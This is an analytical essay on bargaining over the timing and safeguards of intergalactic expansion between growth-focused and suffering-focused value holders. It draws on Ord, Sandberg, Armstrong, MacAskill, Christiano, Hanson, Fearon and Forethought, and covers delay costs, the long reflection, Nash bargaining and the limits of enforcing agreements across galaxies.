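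Someone with growth values cares more about the total number of galaxies reached than about any one arrival. A year's delay shortens the probes' reach by one part in 16.5 billion, so an equal proportional gain in speed makes up for it. Probes that can already maintain 99 percent of light speed can gain at most another 1 percent, so it is never worth waiting more than about 165 million years for speed alone. Coasting probes have more to gain, since launching at almost the speed of light would let them reach about 50 percent more galaxies than launching at 99 percent.

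While probes are still improving, the growth side concedes nothing by waiting, because it would have waited anyway. Forethought suggests that it may be best to delay expansion until technology is close to its limits.

Competition can undermine a plan to wait. In the comments on Armstrong's *To reduce astronomical waste*, one reader predicts that people would launch slow probes early to get the best places nearby, then try to copy or steal better engines from whoever had done the research. Sandberg considers two groups with the same technology. If each can see the other's actions, the one with more resources can send a faster probe to every target and take everything. The weaker group therefore has a reason to launch early and in secret. An agreement to wait would probably have to promise the weaker group a share in order to hold.

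### Claiming galaxies and leaving them empty

Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a civilisation might send probes everywhere even if it had no wish to use what they found. These "police probes" could stay unobtrusively in each galaxy and stop anyone else from changing it. A government might want them to keep out aliens, or to stop a rebellious group from escaping for good, which would take only a few fast probes. The surest way to prevent such an escape is to reach the other galaxies first. Under the proposed compromise, the probes would do the same job but create no minds until the guarantee was met.

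Holding a galaxy may be easier than it sounds. Sandberg assumes that nobody would gain by invading, because the occupant could destroy the resources instead of giving them up. Armstrong and Sandberg also point out that two or three generations of probes could reach every star. That leaves few chances for the original instructions to change, compared with a slow spread from star to star over many generations.

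The growth side would lose very little. Suppose the probes travel at 99 percent of light speed, and people meet the guarantee a million years after launch and announce it by radio. The signal gains one light-year on the probes for every 100 years it travels, so it overtakes them 99 million light-years from home. Only about one in 4.5 million reachable galaxies is closer than that. In the rest, permission to settle arrives before the probe does, so the growth side loses no time.

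This works for waits of up to about 165 million years. After that, the expansion of space starts to carry the most distant probes beyond the reach of any signal from home. Those probes would have to determine for themselves whether the guarantee had been met, or leave their galaxies empty forever.

Even if the wait is short, the two sides would disagree about what the probes should do if no signal arrives. If a catastrophe destroys civilisation before it can send the signal, the growth side would want the probes to go ahead anyway, since otherwise nobody would ever use the galaxies, while the suffering-focused side would want them to do nothing. Claiming first therefore removes the risk of waiting only if the suffering-focused side accepts probes that can eventually act without permission.

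### Whether a colder universe rewards waiting

Probes in the nearest galaxies, or in every galaxy if the wait were longer, would sit beside unused resources. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, argue that leaving resources unused could be a huge advantage. They propose that aliens may have already claimed their galaxies and gone quiet until the universe cools. They call this aestivation, the hot-season equivalent of hibernation.

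The argument starts from a limit on computing. Erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Computers can avoid most erasing by running their steps reversibly, but they still have to erase bits to correct errors and to clear memory. A fixed store of energy therefore pays for more erasing at lower temperatures. The background radiation that fills space is now at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. It will cool as space expands until, in about 1.4 trillion years, it reaches a floor of roughly 10^-30 degrees.

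At that temperature, each unit of energy would power about 10^30 times as much computing as it does today. The mass of the Earth, used that late, would power more computing than the observable universe could if used today. Sandberg and colleagues accept that real hardware would fall short of this, because below about a hundred-millionth of a degree, quantum effects cause more errors than heat does. Cooling only to that point would still allow more than 200 million times as much computing as today.

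If this argument is right, a growth-minded civilisation that values computation should claim everything early and use it late for its own benefit. The suffering-focused side would then get hundreds of billions of years of delay without conceding anything.

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reply that computing is limited by negentropy, the amount by which matter could still become more disordered, rather than by energy. Erasing one bit of information moves one bit of disorder somewhere else. Any matter that isn't yet fully disordered can take it, whereas Sandberg and colleagues assume that it has to go into the background radiation.

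A hot object and a cold one are enough. An engine running between them can power the erasing and push the disorder into the cold object, until both reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase is

(S_max − S) / ln 2,

where S is the disorder of the two objects at the start and S_max is their disorder once they reach the same temperature. The temperature of the background radiation doesn't appear in the formula, so the answer is the same today as in a trillion years.

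The cooling sky does help a civilisation that has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every temperature difference within it. The only difference left is between that matter and the sky, so the civilisation benefits from waiting until the sky is as cold as it will get. Bennett and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to wait before a civilisation has used up those other differences. They add that the falling temperature is another reason to take control of as much matter as possible, even cold, inert matter. So the two groups disagree about when to use resources, but both favour claiming them early.

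The objection seems right to me. Sandberg confirmed that Bennett and colleagues had summarised the argument fairly, so the dispute isn't a misunderstanding. But Bennett and colleagues warn that their simple model leaves out features of an expanding universe.

### What unused resources lose

Without the bonus, the growth side has no reason of its own to leave galaxies idle for a trillion years. But Bennett and colleagues' formula also implies that idle resources keep their value unless they run down by themselves, so how much the growth side loses by waiting depends on how fast they run down.

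Stars run down by shining, but Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star turns only about 0.07 percent of its mass into light over its whole life. Settlers who could use black holes to extract 5.7 percent of that mass as energy could therefore wait until every star had burnt out and lose only about

0.07 / 5.7 ≈ 1.2 percent

of that energy.

Some matter is also lost to black holes. About 2.5 percent of the matter that goes into new stars ends up in them, and settlers could still draw energy from it but could no longer build with it. Some gas also escapes when galaxies collide, or when bursts of star formation blow it out. A probe could try to prevent some of this, but Sandberg and colleagues find that steering whole galaxies away from collisions would use up nearly all the ordinary matter it was meant to save.

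Settlers who can live only on starlight lose much more by delaying use, because stars burn out even after they are claimed. Claiming first also doesn't help people who discount the future or care mainly about those alive today, unless they can use something nearby in the meantime.

### Possession before permission

The main objection to claiming first is that it gives the growth side nearly everything it wants at the start. A probe that can hold a galaxy needs factories, power and an artificial intelligence to run them, which is most of what it would need to fill the galaxy with minds. Once the probes have left, the suffering-focused side has lost most of its leverage, and only the probes' programming keeps the galaxies empty.

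The lock would at least be simpler than the welfare guarantee. To permit only good lives, people have to know which minds suffer and how to protect them. A ban on running any minds avoids most of that work, but the programs that run the probes might themselves be able to suffer. Self-copying machines around every star in billions of galaxies would run an enormous number of these programs. Before launch, people would have to settle at least whether the programs can suffer, and then show that the lock would hold in every copy for billions of years.

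If it did hold, the suffering-focused side might prefer claiming first to simple postponement. The probes would keep out aliens who might cause more suffering, as well as any group from Earth that had refused to sign the agreement. If nobody ever met the guarantee, the galaxies would stay empty and protected, which is close to the best outcome opponents of expansion could hope for. But if the growth side can open the lock alone, the other side has very little protection, and if the suffering-focused side has a veto, the growth side has spent its resources guarding galaxies it may never be allowed to use.

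Sandberg argues that in space settlement generally, bad rules, or none, when settlements lose contact could lead to enormous waste, because nobody can enforce coordination over very large distances. Claiming first therefore requires good rules for holding galaxies before launch, even if the rules for using them come later.

### Starting with the Solar System

A more cautious first step would let people settle the Solar System but ban launches beyond it. Patient people with growth values would lose no more than from any other delay of the same length, and would gain some protection against disasters on Earth. They would also lose little of their ability to launch later. Armstrong and Sandberg describe how machines could take Mercury apart to build solar collectors around the Sun. The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels, and each new batch of collectors powers more mining.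 On their assumptions, the project takes 31 years. Within hours, the collectors could then gather enough energy for launches to every reachable galaxy.

That is awkward for the suffering-focused side, because the inhabitants of a well-developed Solar System could break the ban at very short notice. Armstrong and Sandberg expect that as a civilisation's energy supply grows, smaller groups within it will come closer to being able to launch by themselves. Inspectors would then have to watch many possible launchers instead of a few.

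Adding the neighbouring stars would make the ban even harder to enforce. In one of Sandberg's examples, two groups race to a destination 200 light-years away. The richer group leaves immediately at 83 percent of light speed and arrives after 240 years. The poorer group can reach only 55 percent, so the trip would take it 361 years. But if it first gathers resources from nearby stars, it can launch a faster probe and arrive after 214 years. A few decades among the nearest stars can be a bigger advantage than a head start, so a treaty that let only some people use those stars would shift the balance of power.

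The limit would also come under pressure sooner than most people expect. *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019) points out that people are bad at judging exponential growth. A resource still seems plentiful when they have used an eighth of it, but three more doublings use it up. The paper proposes treating one-eighth as a warning to slow down.

Humanity now uses about 12 trillion watts, by Ord's figures, and the Sun puts out about 4 × 10^26 watts, which is 45 doublings more. If energy use grew by 2 percent a year, it would double every 35 years and reach the Sun's entire output in about 1,600 years. It would pass an eighth of that output only a century earlier. So if people had to stay in the Solar System for a million years, they would have to stop growing at this rate almost at the beginning, or they would want more room long before the wait ended.

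The suffering-focused side would exempt one star out of at least 10^21 within reach. By Bostrom's higher estimate, though, that star could support 10^25 simulated minds, more than enough for a moral catastrophe. It would make sense to apply the guarantee at home first. People could then see how settlers with abundant energy treat the minds they create, while everyone was still close enough to intervene.

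The table compares the three kinds of restraint for probes that can sustain 99 percent of light speed. It assumes that waiting is safe, that there are no rivals, and that every settled galaxy contains the same amount of suffering.

| Restraint | Cost to growth values | Protection against suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a million years later | 0.018% of reachable galaxies | Strong if launch depends on the guarantee. The delay alone prevents only 0.018% of the suffering. |
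| Travel at half the speed | 87.5% of reachable galaxies | Prevents 87.5% of the suffering, but makes the remaining galaxies no safer. |
| Claim now, populate a million years later | Almost nothing, if the signal to settle gets through | As strong as leaving later wherever the lock holds, and none where it fails. |

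## A pause for deliberation, worked through as a bargain

A later launch helps the suffering-focused side mainly by giving people time to learn before it. The best-known plan for using that time is the long reflection, a period in which a civilisation that has made itself safe delays irreversible steps, such as spreading to the stars, while it works out what is worth doing there. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects two 2018 interviews in which the philosopher William MacAskill described the idea.

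MacAskill starts by noting that people have often been confident and terribly wrong. Aristotle was brilliant and took morality seriously, yet he defended slavery, so people today probably hold some beliefs that later generations will find just as abhorrent. In one interview, MacAskill imagines ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable before anyone settles other stars. In the other, he suggests perhaps a million years. He thinks either period is short for a civilisation that might last billions of years, like the few minutes a person should spend thinking before choosing a career.

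At Ord's rate, a 10,000-year reflection would lose one part in 550,000 of the reachable universe. Ord would also begin the reflection only once existential risk is low and likely to stay low, which removes most of the risk of waiting by assumption.

MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, now treats the reflection as one version of "viatopia", his word for a society that is on track for a near-best future without having chosen a destination. He expects that superintelligent AI could do so much thinking so fast that the reflection might take little calendar time. Reflection could also overlap with expansion. Aldred (2024), in *Long Reflection Reading List*, quotes Owen Cotton-Barratt's suggestion that people could go on reflecting into the deep future as new questions come up, and finds it plausible that expansion should begin before they finish.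 That would suit the growth side better than the suffering-focused side, because if settlers in a distant galaxy reach a terrible conclusion, it may be impossible for anyone to help.

### Christiano's estimate

In his 2021 essay *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Paul Christiano looks for a way for people to deliberate slowly without first stopping all competition. A full pause would have to halt wars and any economic development that could give someone an advantage later. He would prefer that people let AI systems compete on their behalf, earning money and keeping them safe, while they work out what they want at their own pace.

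A commenter asked how this could work in a race into space, where the fastest settlers leave first and may soon be out of contact. Christiano was not very worried. He estimated that each year of delay loses about a billionth of the future's value. That is 5.5 times Ord's figure for receding galaxies and ten times the rate in Christiano's own 2013 post. He gave no derivation, but even at this rate a thousand-year pause would lose only about a millionth of that value.

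He also expects strong global coordination before anyone settles space, because thinking should be much faster than travelling. If digital minds eventually think a million times faster than people do, MacAskill's million years of philosophy would take one calendar year. Groups could reach a grand compromise before the ships left, or put a trusted delegate on every ship.

The commenter pointed out that this doesn't help if biological humans have to take part, since they would think no faster than they do now. Christiano agreed that their deliberation would finish late. He had imagined them having ten years or more, perhaps a generation, and conceded that even this might be unrealistic. His best guess was that fast agreements would stop slow thinkers from losing their share, but he didn't think it was very likely to be right.

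Wei Dai, another commenter, argued that good habits of reasoning spread partly because societies without them lost wars or fell behind, and that nobody knows what would maintain those habits without competition. Dai thought bad deliberation would probably lose more than half of all potential value. Christiano guessed that about 10 percent would be lost to mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 percent to ones that are harder to avoid.

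Even at Christiano's lower estimate of a billionth a year, it would take about 100 million years of delay to lose 10 percent, which makes speed look unimportant. But if Dai is right, more time alone won't fix the problem. *The Long (Self-)Correction* makes a similar point about powerful technologies in general. It argues that people are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad, and that correcting such flaws will take a long process that may fail.

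### Hanson's objection

In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) thinks the plan would require a world government and might never end. Most irreversible change comes from many small choices pushing in the same direction, and within a few decades it becomes too difficult to undo. Preventing that for centuries would take much more intrusive control than preventing a nuclear war or deflecting an asteroid. People would also get used to a static world of debate, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the debate required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. Hanson quotes Felix Stocker, who asks why a society capable of 10,000 years of collective philosophy would ever want to stop.

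Goldstein and Salib (2026) quantify the first problem in *Liberalism Forever*. An economy growing by 3 percent a year becomes roughly 360 times larger in 200 years, so people couldn't spend those 200 years preparing for radical change unless they also prevented it. They also aren't sure what supporters of reflection want to add if reflection just means the arguing that free societies already do. Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, worries that restricting material progress could also make people less rational and less capable of moral progress.

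These objections are strong against freezing a whole society but weaker against a ban on launches beyond the Solar System, which would leave people free to change almost everything else. Hanson accepts that it might be possible to slow change in a few areas for a limited time. But tens of thousands of years is hardly a limited time in his sense, and a ban that long would also restrict growth at home once people were using the Sun's whole output. The growth side has good reason to want an end date that no small group can veto.

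### An illustrative bargain

The example below shows how long a delay two sides might agree on. Its numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the odds or how fast people would learn.

Without a deal, the suffering-focused side opposes expansion and has a probability p = 1 percent of blocking it permanently. If that opposition fails, the growth side launches immediately with no safeguards. By definition, a certain launch of this kind is worth 1 to the growth side and causes 1 unit of suffering. The expected value of no deal is therefore 0.99 for the growth side, and the expected suffering is 0.99 units.

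Under the deal, the suffering-focused side drops its opposition and the growth side waits T years. The growth side loses c = 1.8 × 10^-10 of the total for each year it waits, which is Ord's figure of one part in 5.5 billion. During the wait, people learn how to settle space more humanely, so the expected suffering falls as e^(−T/τ), with τ = 10,000 years, and halves about every 6,900 years.

The growth side gains p − cT from the deal, and the suffering-focused side gains 1 − p − e^(−T/τ). The growth side would accept any wait up to 56 million years, when its loss from waiting would equal its expected loss from being blocked. The suffering-focused side needs a wait of about 100 years for the deal to prevent more suffering than a 1 percent chance of stopping everything. Any delay between 100 years and 56 million years leaves both better off.

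To pick one deal, the two sides could use the Nash bargaining solution. The mathematician John Nash showed that only the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains always meets a few reasonable conditions. No other deal should be better for both sides, and the deal should treat them alike if their positions are the same. It shouldn't depend on the units in which either side measures value, and removing options that the sides wouldn't have chosen shouldn't change it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply the same method to a person torn between moral theories, with the theories as the bargainers.

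Here the product is

(p − cT) × (1 − p − e^(−T/τ)).

Lengthening the delay shrinks the first factor and raises the second. The product is highest when one more year would shrink the growth side's gain by the same percentage as it raises the other side's. When the yearly cost is very low, that happens at about

T ≈ τ × ln(p / cτ) = 10,000 × ln(0.01 / 0.0000018) ≈ 86,000 years.

The growth side loses 0.0016 percent of its value, or roughly 310,000 galaxies, and no longer faces the 1 percent chance of being blocked. Expected suffering falls from 99 percent to 0.018 percent of what an immediate launch would cause. Each side gets more than 99.8 percent of the most it could have gained.

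| Change to the example | Agreed delay | Loss to growth values | Suffering left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86,000 years | 0.0016% | 0.018% |
| Chance of blocking is 0.1% | 63,000 years | 0.0011% | 0.18% |
| Chance of blocking is 10% | 110,000 years | 0.002% | 0.0016% |
| Learning is 100 times slower | 4 million years | 0.07% | 1.9% |
| Delay costs one in a billion a year | 69,000 years | 0.007% | 0.1% |
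| Delay costs one in a million a year | 4,500 years | 0.45% | 64% |

The second and third rows show that raising the chance of blocking expansion a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 10 percent, less than doubles the delay. This suggests that making threats would gain relatively little. The pace of learning and how much is lost by waiting both matter far more.

In the last row, waiting loses 5,500 times as much value as it would from receding galaxies alone, perhaps because of a small yearly risk of catastrophe. The growth side would now refuse to wait more than 10,000 years, and the bargain settles on about 4,500 years. Both sides still gain, but nearly two-thirds of the suffering remains, so the suffering-focused side gets a little over a third of what it could have had.

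If waiting brings a loss of 1 in 10,000 a year, the bargain fails, because the growth side would wait at most 100 years and the suffering-focused side would need slightly more. While the chance of blocking is small, changing it doesn't help, because both limits change in nearly the same proportion. A deal is possible only if waiting loses less per year than 1/τ, the fraction of the suffering that people learn to prevent in the first year.

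### What the calculation leaves out

The model assumes that learning can eventually remove almost all the suffering, which may be impossible. If half of it turns out to be unavoidable, the agreed delay barely changes, at about 86,400 years, but half the suffering remains. The length of a delay is therefore a poor measure of how well the suffering-focused side has done. That side would learn more from tying the launch to a welfare guarantee, which would also let the growth side leave early if research went well.

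Things could also get worse during the wait. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, thinks most expected future suffering comes from cases where events pass a point of no return and compassionate people never get control. But the model assumes that somebody is always learning and able to use what they learn.

The growth side might also have waited without a deal, for faster probes or to correct its own moral mistakes. If it would have waited 50,000 years anyway, learning would already have removed more than 99 percent of the suffering. By the same calculation, the deal would add another 86,000 years to address the remaining 0.7 percent. The suffering-focused side would do better to use its bargaining power to ask for something else.

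Both sides in the model care only about expected totals. That excludes people who could not accept even one disaster, and people who want to see other stars in their own lifetimes. The model also assumes that both sides keep their promises for 86,000 years, which would need a means of enforcement that nobody has yet built.

### Paying in galaxies instead

The growth side could offer the suffering-focused side a share s of the galaxies to leave empty. Compared with no deal, the growth side would gain p − s. Expected suffering would change from 1 − p to 1 − s, so the suffering-focused side would gain s − p. These gains add up to zero, so no such trade can help both sides.

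A delay in which nobody learns anything has the same defect, because it loses galaxies and prevents suffering in equal proportion. The whole benefit of the 86,000-year deal comes from learning. If the growth side gave up the same 0.0016 percent by leaving galaxies empty, it would prevent 0.0016 percent of the suffering. The delay prevents over 60,000 times as much.

Giving up galaxies works better as a concession if the growth side values each extra galaxy less than the last. If someone values every tenfold increase equally, going from ten galaxies to a hundred is worth as much to them as going from a billion to ten billion. That person would give up as many as 21 percent of 20 billion galaxies to avoid a 1 percent chance of having only one.

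MacAskill also mentions the option of dividing the universe equally among ten billion people and letting them trade. With 20 billion reachable galaxies, each person would get two. If 1 percent of owners were suffering-focused, they could leave their galaxies empty, which would prevent 1 percent of the suffering. They would probably prevent much more by letting others settle those galaxies in return for safeguards everywhere else.

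Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes such a trade between two galaxy owners, one who wants pleasure and one who wants freedom. Each adjusts their own society slightly to suit the other. Even if each owner then gets 99.999 percent of the possible value from both galaxies, that only doubles what each had before. The limit of doubling applies to two equal owners whose values are linear. A side with 1 percent of the galaxies could in principle gain up to a hundredfold, so the suffering-focused side has more to gain from safeguards if it starts out weak.

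Larger gains are possible if nearly everyone cares a little about the same thing. Forethought imagines a million galaxy owners who each value their private project a thousand times as much as a shared good. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets a million times as much of something worth a thousandth as much to them, and ends up a thousand times better off. Preventing extreme suffering could be such a good, since many people on the growth side want it too. But each owner would prefer that the others contribute. Forethought thinks this problem is hard to solve with voluntary contracts and that taxes might work better.

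Goldstein and Salib would rather give people clear property rights in space and let markets reallocate them, even if the first owners are whoever arrives first. That may be sensible for most resources, but minds that suffer inside someone else's galaxy may own nothing and have no say in any sale. The suffering-focused side would still need rules to protect them.

The best payment for the growth side to combine with delay may be money for research. If this money doubled the speed of learning in the example, it would cut the agreed delay from 86,000 to about 47,000 years and halve the remaining suffering.

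### Deals that disappear when people learn too much

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives a reason to bargain before reflecting, although the points above could suggest waiting until everyone understands what is at stake. Some deals are possible only while both sides are uncertain. For example, a homeowner can insure a house against a lightning strike only before it happens.

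Forethought's main example has the United States and China each facing a 50 percent chance of taking control of nearly all future resources. The winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1. Both value resources by order of magnitude, so each would value the gamble at only 100 guaranteed units. An even split would give each 5,000. If the odds shift to 99 to 1, the favourite won't accept less than about 91 percent of the resources. The surplus, which is what remains after giving each side the least it would accept, drops from 98 percent of the total to about 9 percent.

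Forethought also shows that the expected surplus shrinks with time, whatever the starting odds. If both sides reason well from the same evidence, their estimate of the odds today equals the average of what they expect to believe tomorrow. But the surplus falls more when the odds move towards certainty than it rises when they move the same distance back, so waiting for new evidence reduces the surplus on average.

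The same thing happens in the illustrative bargain, even though neither side minds risk. Suppose a court ruling next year will change the chance of blocking expansion from 1 percent to either zero or 2 percent, with equal odds. If it falls to zero, the growth side has no reason to bargain and launches without safeguards. If it rises to 2 percent, the two sides agree on a delay of about 93,000 years. The expected suffering from waiting is therefore about 50 percent, compared with 0.018 percent from signing the 86,000-year deal now.

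The growth side would slightly prefer to wait for the ruling, because its expected delay would then be only about 47,000 years. So the suffering-focused side should offer better terms now. An agreed delay of 40,000 years would leave 1.8 percent of the suffering, and both sides would do better than if they waited. Forethought similarly concludes that, among the great powers, the weaker party gains most from an early deal, so it can make concessions to the stronger party and still benefit.

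Uncertainty about moral and scientific questions can also make trades possible. In another of Forethought's examples, Ava thinks resources would do 100 times as much good if a certain moral theory is true, which has a 10 percent chance of being the case, and Ben values resources the same either way. They start with 50 units each. Ben promises Ava all his units if the theory turns out to be true, and she promises him 6 of hers if it doesn't. Ben's expected value rises slightly, from 50 to 50.4, while Ava's nearly doubles, from 545 to 1,040.

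The two sides could make a similar trade about whether the programs that settlers rely on can suffer. If research shows that they can, the growth side accepts a much stricter guarantee. If research shows that they can't, the suffering-focused side drops its remaining objections about the programs and accepts an earlier launch. They would have to agree to this before the answer is known, because afterwards the side that has to concede would get nothing in return.

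### Signing early and launching late

Forethought takes seriously the risk that early deals will be foolish. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became enormously rich. People who sign away galaxies before they understand the value of what they are giving up could make the same mistake permanently.

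Forethought suggests testing whether people understand a deal before they sign it, and letting an agreed judge cancel it later if the reasoning turns out to have been bad from the start. It would also limit how much anyone can commit, perhaps to 10 percent of their eventual claim. A million-year delay falls well within that limit, because the growth side would lose only 0.018 percent. Delay is also easier to correct than most concessions. Unlike a launch, it can be ended if both sides agree. If they discover after 5,000 years that the wait was pointless, the growth side will have lost about one part in a million.

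The suffering-focused side takes the bigger risk by signing early, since it gives up its opposition in return for a promise about a distant future. One response is to sign for a short period and then renegotiate. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed a review after 30 years, and Forethought thinks this may have made signing possible. But if the growth side is stronger by the time of the review, it can demand better terms, and both sides may race to strengthen their positions beforehand. Goldstein and Salib doubt that bargainers would want very strong, very long commitments when contracts, elections and laws already offer many weaker kinds. That's a fair point about a promise lasting decades, but if the promise has to last until the probes leave, the weaker kinds would probably fail when they were needed most.

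The two sides should therefore sign an agreement early and delay the launch, provided that little is lost by waiting. Before anyone knows who will control the launch sites, they should settle how much expected suffering is acceptable, who will judge it, and what happens if people never agree. They can leave open which minds can suffer and how to protect them, since the purpose of waiting is to find out. The agreement should also let the growth side leave sooner if waiting becomes dangerous. In the example, a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 would remove any reason for the deal.

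## What launching a probe does to the bargain

Either side can still change its mind until the probes leave. Afterwards, people may be unable to get new orders to a probe before it arrives, find out what it did there, or make it obey. These limits depend on distance in different ways, so a launch to the nearest star isn't irreversible in the same way as a launch to a distant galaxy.

### Orders that can still catch a probe

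Light outruns any probe, so a message sent later can arrive first. A probe travelling at a fraction f of light speed takes D/f years to cover D light-years, while light takes D years. A signal sent T years after launch therefore reaches the destination before the probe if

T < D × (1/f − 1).

If a probe travels at 99 percent of light speed, people have about 16 days to change their minds about sending it to the nearest star, 25,000 years for Andromeda, and 10 million years for a galaxy a billion light-years away. Slower probes allow more time. A probe at half the speed of light gives them about four years for the nearest star and 2.5 million for Andromeda.

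The expansion of space barely affects this result if the probe keeps up its average speed, because expansion delays the probe and the signal in the same proportion. Orders can also reach a settlement long after the probe lands. Repeating Ord's calculation shows that a galaxy a billion light-years away stays within range of signals from Earth for another 48 billion years, and one 10 billion light-years away for about 8 billion years.

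If researchers discovered a century after launch that some program on board could suffer, they could still send a correction to every probe bound for another large galaxy. But the probes would need receivers, and someone at home would have to build a powerful transmitter. Ord notes that today's television broadcasts will reach the edge of the affectable universe, but they will be so spread out and stretched that they may be impossible to detect there. The probes would also need a way to distinguish genuine orders from forged ones. Whoever controlled the transmitter would have some influence over billions of galaxies, and each side would worry about the other taking control of it.

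### Reports that never come back

Finding out what happened is harder than sending an order, because the news has to travel back over the same distance. A traveller at light speed can report home only from within 8.25 billion light-years, which is half the maximum reach. Ord points out that explorers could go twice as far, but only by cutting themselves off from Earth forever.

Only an eighth of the reachable galaxies are close enough for light from settlers there to ever reach Earth. Nobody on Earth could ever check, even with telescopes, whether settlers kept the agreement in the other seven-eighths.

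Slower probes can report from a larger share of the galaxies they reach, because the report travels faster than they did. At half the speed of light, that share is about 30 percent. But these probes reach far fewer galaxies, so the number of galaxies that could send a report falls from about 2.5 billion to 740 million.

Even if a report reveals a violation, a reply has to cross the distance a third time, after the probe and the report. A reply can arrive only within a third of the maximum radius, which contains one in 27 of the reachable galaxies. The table gives times since launch for probes that maintain 99 percent of light speed, based on Ord's model of the universe's expansion.

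| Destination | Latest order that beats the probe | First report reaches Earth | Reply reaches the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest star | 16 days | 8.5 years | 13 years |
| Andromeda | 25,000 years | 5 million years | 7.5 million years |
| 1 billion light-years away | 10 million years | 2.2 billion years | 3.4 billion years |
| 7 billion light-years away | 70 million years | 33 billion years | never |
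| 10 billion light-years away | 100 million years | never | never |

The farther a probe is going, the longer people have to stop it before it arrives, and the less they can do if something goes wrong afterwards. If it is going to the nearest star, they have almost no time to change their minds but could respond to bad news within a human lifetime.

A good first report also proves little about what happens later. Ord explains that we can see only the first part of the history of a galaxy outside our group, however long we watch. Its light grows dimmer and redder, and events there seem to slow as they approach a moment we never see. For a galaxy a billion light-years away, that moment is about 48 billion years from now. Since Ord expects most lives to come later still, in the era of isolation, inspectors on Earth would miss most of the lives the agreement was meant to protect, even in galaxies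 close enough for reports to reach us.

Settlements in neighbouring galaxies could monitor each other for longer than distant ones could. Ord estimates that nearby galaxy groups could exchange hundreds of round-trip messages before they lose contact. But Forethought expects that neighbours would rather leave each other alone than punish a distant offence, and it may be hard to tell from outside which minds a computer is running.

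### Orders without enforcement

Space law assumes that governments can supervise what they launch. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (Haqq-Misra, 2023) describes how the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 would apply to other stars. Governments must give private missions "authorization and continuing supervision", and they keep jurisdiction over the objects they launch. They must also let other countries' representatives visit their installations, after reasonable notice. Haqq-Misra doubts that such visits would be feasible around another star, and thinks communication delays may force interstellar missions to make some decisions on their own.

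Sending a force to make settlers obey would also be difficult, because they would have time to build defences before it arrived. Forethought warns against launching probes first and sending something to police them later, because the settlers might outrun or overpower it.

Without a police force, people usually keep agreements if they expect to lose future cooperation by cheating. Forethought's example shows why this works badly across galaxies. Earl on Earth agrees to create blissful minds, which Andy values, and Andy agrees to run copies of Earl in Andromeda. If Andy cheats, Earl will have kept his side of the bargain for two million years before he finds out, and Andy will already have gained most of what he wanted. Andy's other trading partners may find out even later.

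The growth side might intend to keep its promise and still be unable to, because the people who sign the treaty won't be the ones who settle the galaxies. Ord warns that a civilisation's values could drift so far that we might say another civilisation had replaced it. Both sides would then have lost what they bargained for, even though neither had cheated.

### The commitment problem

A promise about how settlers will treat the minds they create starts to matter once the probes have left. It is also hardest to enforce then, because the suffering-focused side has little left to withhold.

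Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that one reason governments fight costly wars, even when a peaceful settlement would leave both sides better off, is that a government may be unable to bind itself to the settlement.

Suppose two states are dividing 100 units of something valuable, to be enjoyed over many years. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning a war for all of it, and fighting would use up 5 units for each. War is then worth 45 to each side, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave neither less than 45. But one state is growing stronger, and next year its chance of winning will be 90 percent. War will then be worth only 5 to the weaker state, so the stronger one can demand almost 95. The stronger state would promise the weaker one 46 units to avoid a war today, but next year it would have no reason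 to keep its word, so the weaker state does better by fighting now.

In Fearon's model, this happens even if the two governments understand each other perfectly and neither is especially greedy. The declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept once it is weak, even if it expects no later attack. Reassurances about good intentions therefore don't solve the problem, although a growth side that also wants to prevent suffering would be less tempted to break its promise.

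For the proposed compromise, the damage depends on how strong the opponents are to begin with. With the 1 percent chance of blocking expansion from the illustrative bargain, refusing a deal leaves 99 percent of the suffering. Suppose the growth side now offers only a promise that would prevent half the suffering if settlers kept it. If q is the probability that they keep it, the share of suffering left is

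1 − 0.5q.

Opponents should accept if q is more than 2 percent, because they give up so little. If they had a 40 percent chance of blocking expansion, q would have to be more than 80 percent. Opponents with little chance of blocking expansion should therefore accept even a doubtful promise, while those with a good chance should insist on something they can verify before launch.

This makes delay a better concession than a promise about distant settlers. The growth side gives up the time before launch, and people can see whether the probes have left. They can also check before launch whether research on suffering and public tests of the probes' designs have been done. If these measures reduce suffering, no one has to enforce a treaty in another galaxy for them to work.

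### Trading one launch at a time

Tomasik hopes that repeated dealings will encourage cooperation, but Fearon describes a case where that reasoning fails. He imagines two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back, though both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. However long they expect to know each other, the threat of retaliation doesn't protect them, because the first betrayal may leave nobody to retaliate. The two sides of the bargain over expansion can still build trust through ordinary politics while expansion is delayed, but after one burst of launches, there might be no later round in which to punish a betrayal.

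In theory, the two sides could trade in small steps. Fearon notes that when states bargain over strategic territory, a commitment problem leads to war only if the smallest piece of land they can transfer causes a sudden jump in military strength. If they can divide the land finely enough, they can keep adjusting the balance. Similarly, the growth side could launch to a few stars at a time and need the suffering-focused side's consent for each new group.

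Self-copying probes undermine this plan, because consent to one launch could turn into consent to all the probe's descendants. Gradual trade would work only if the early probes couldn't copy themselves, or if people could rely on them to stay at their first destination.

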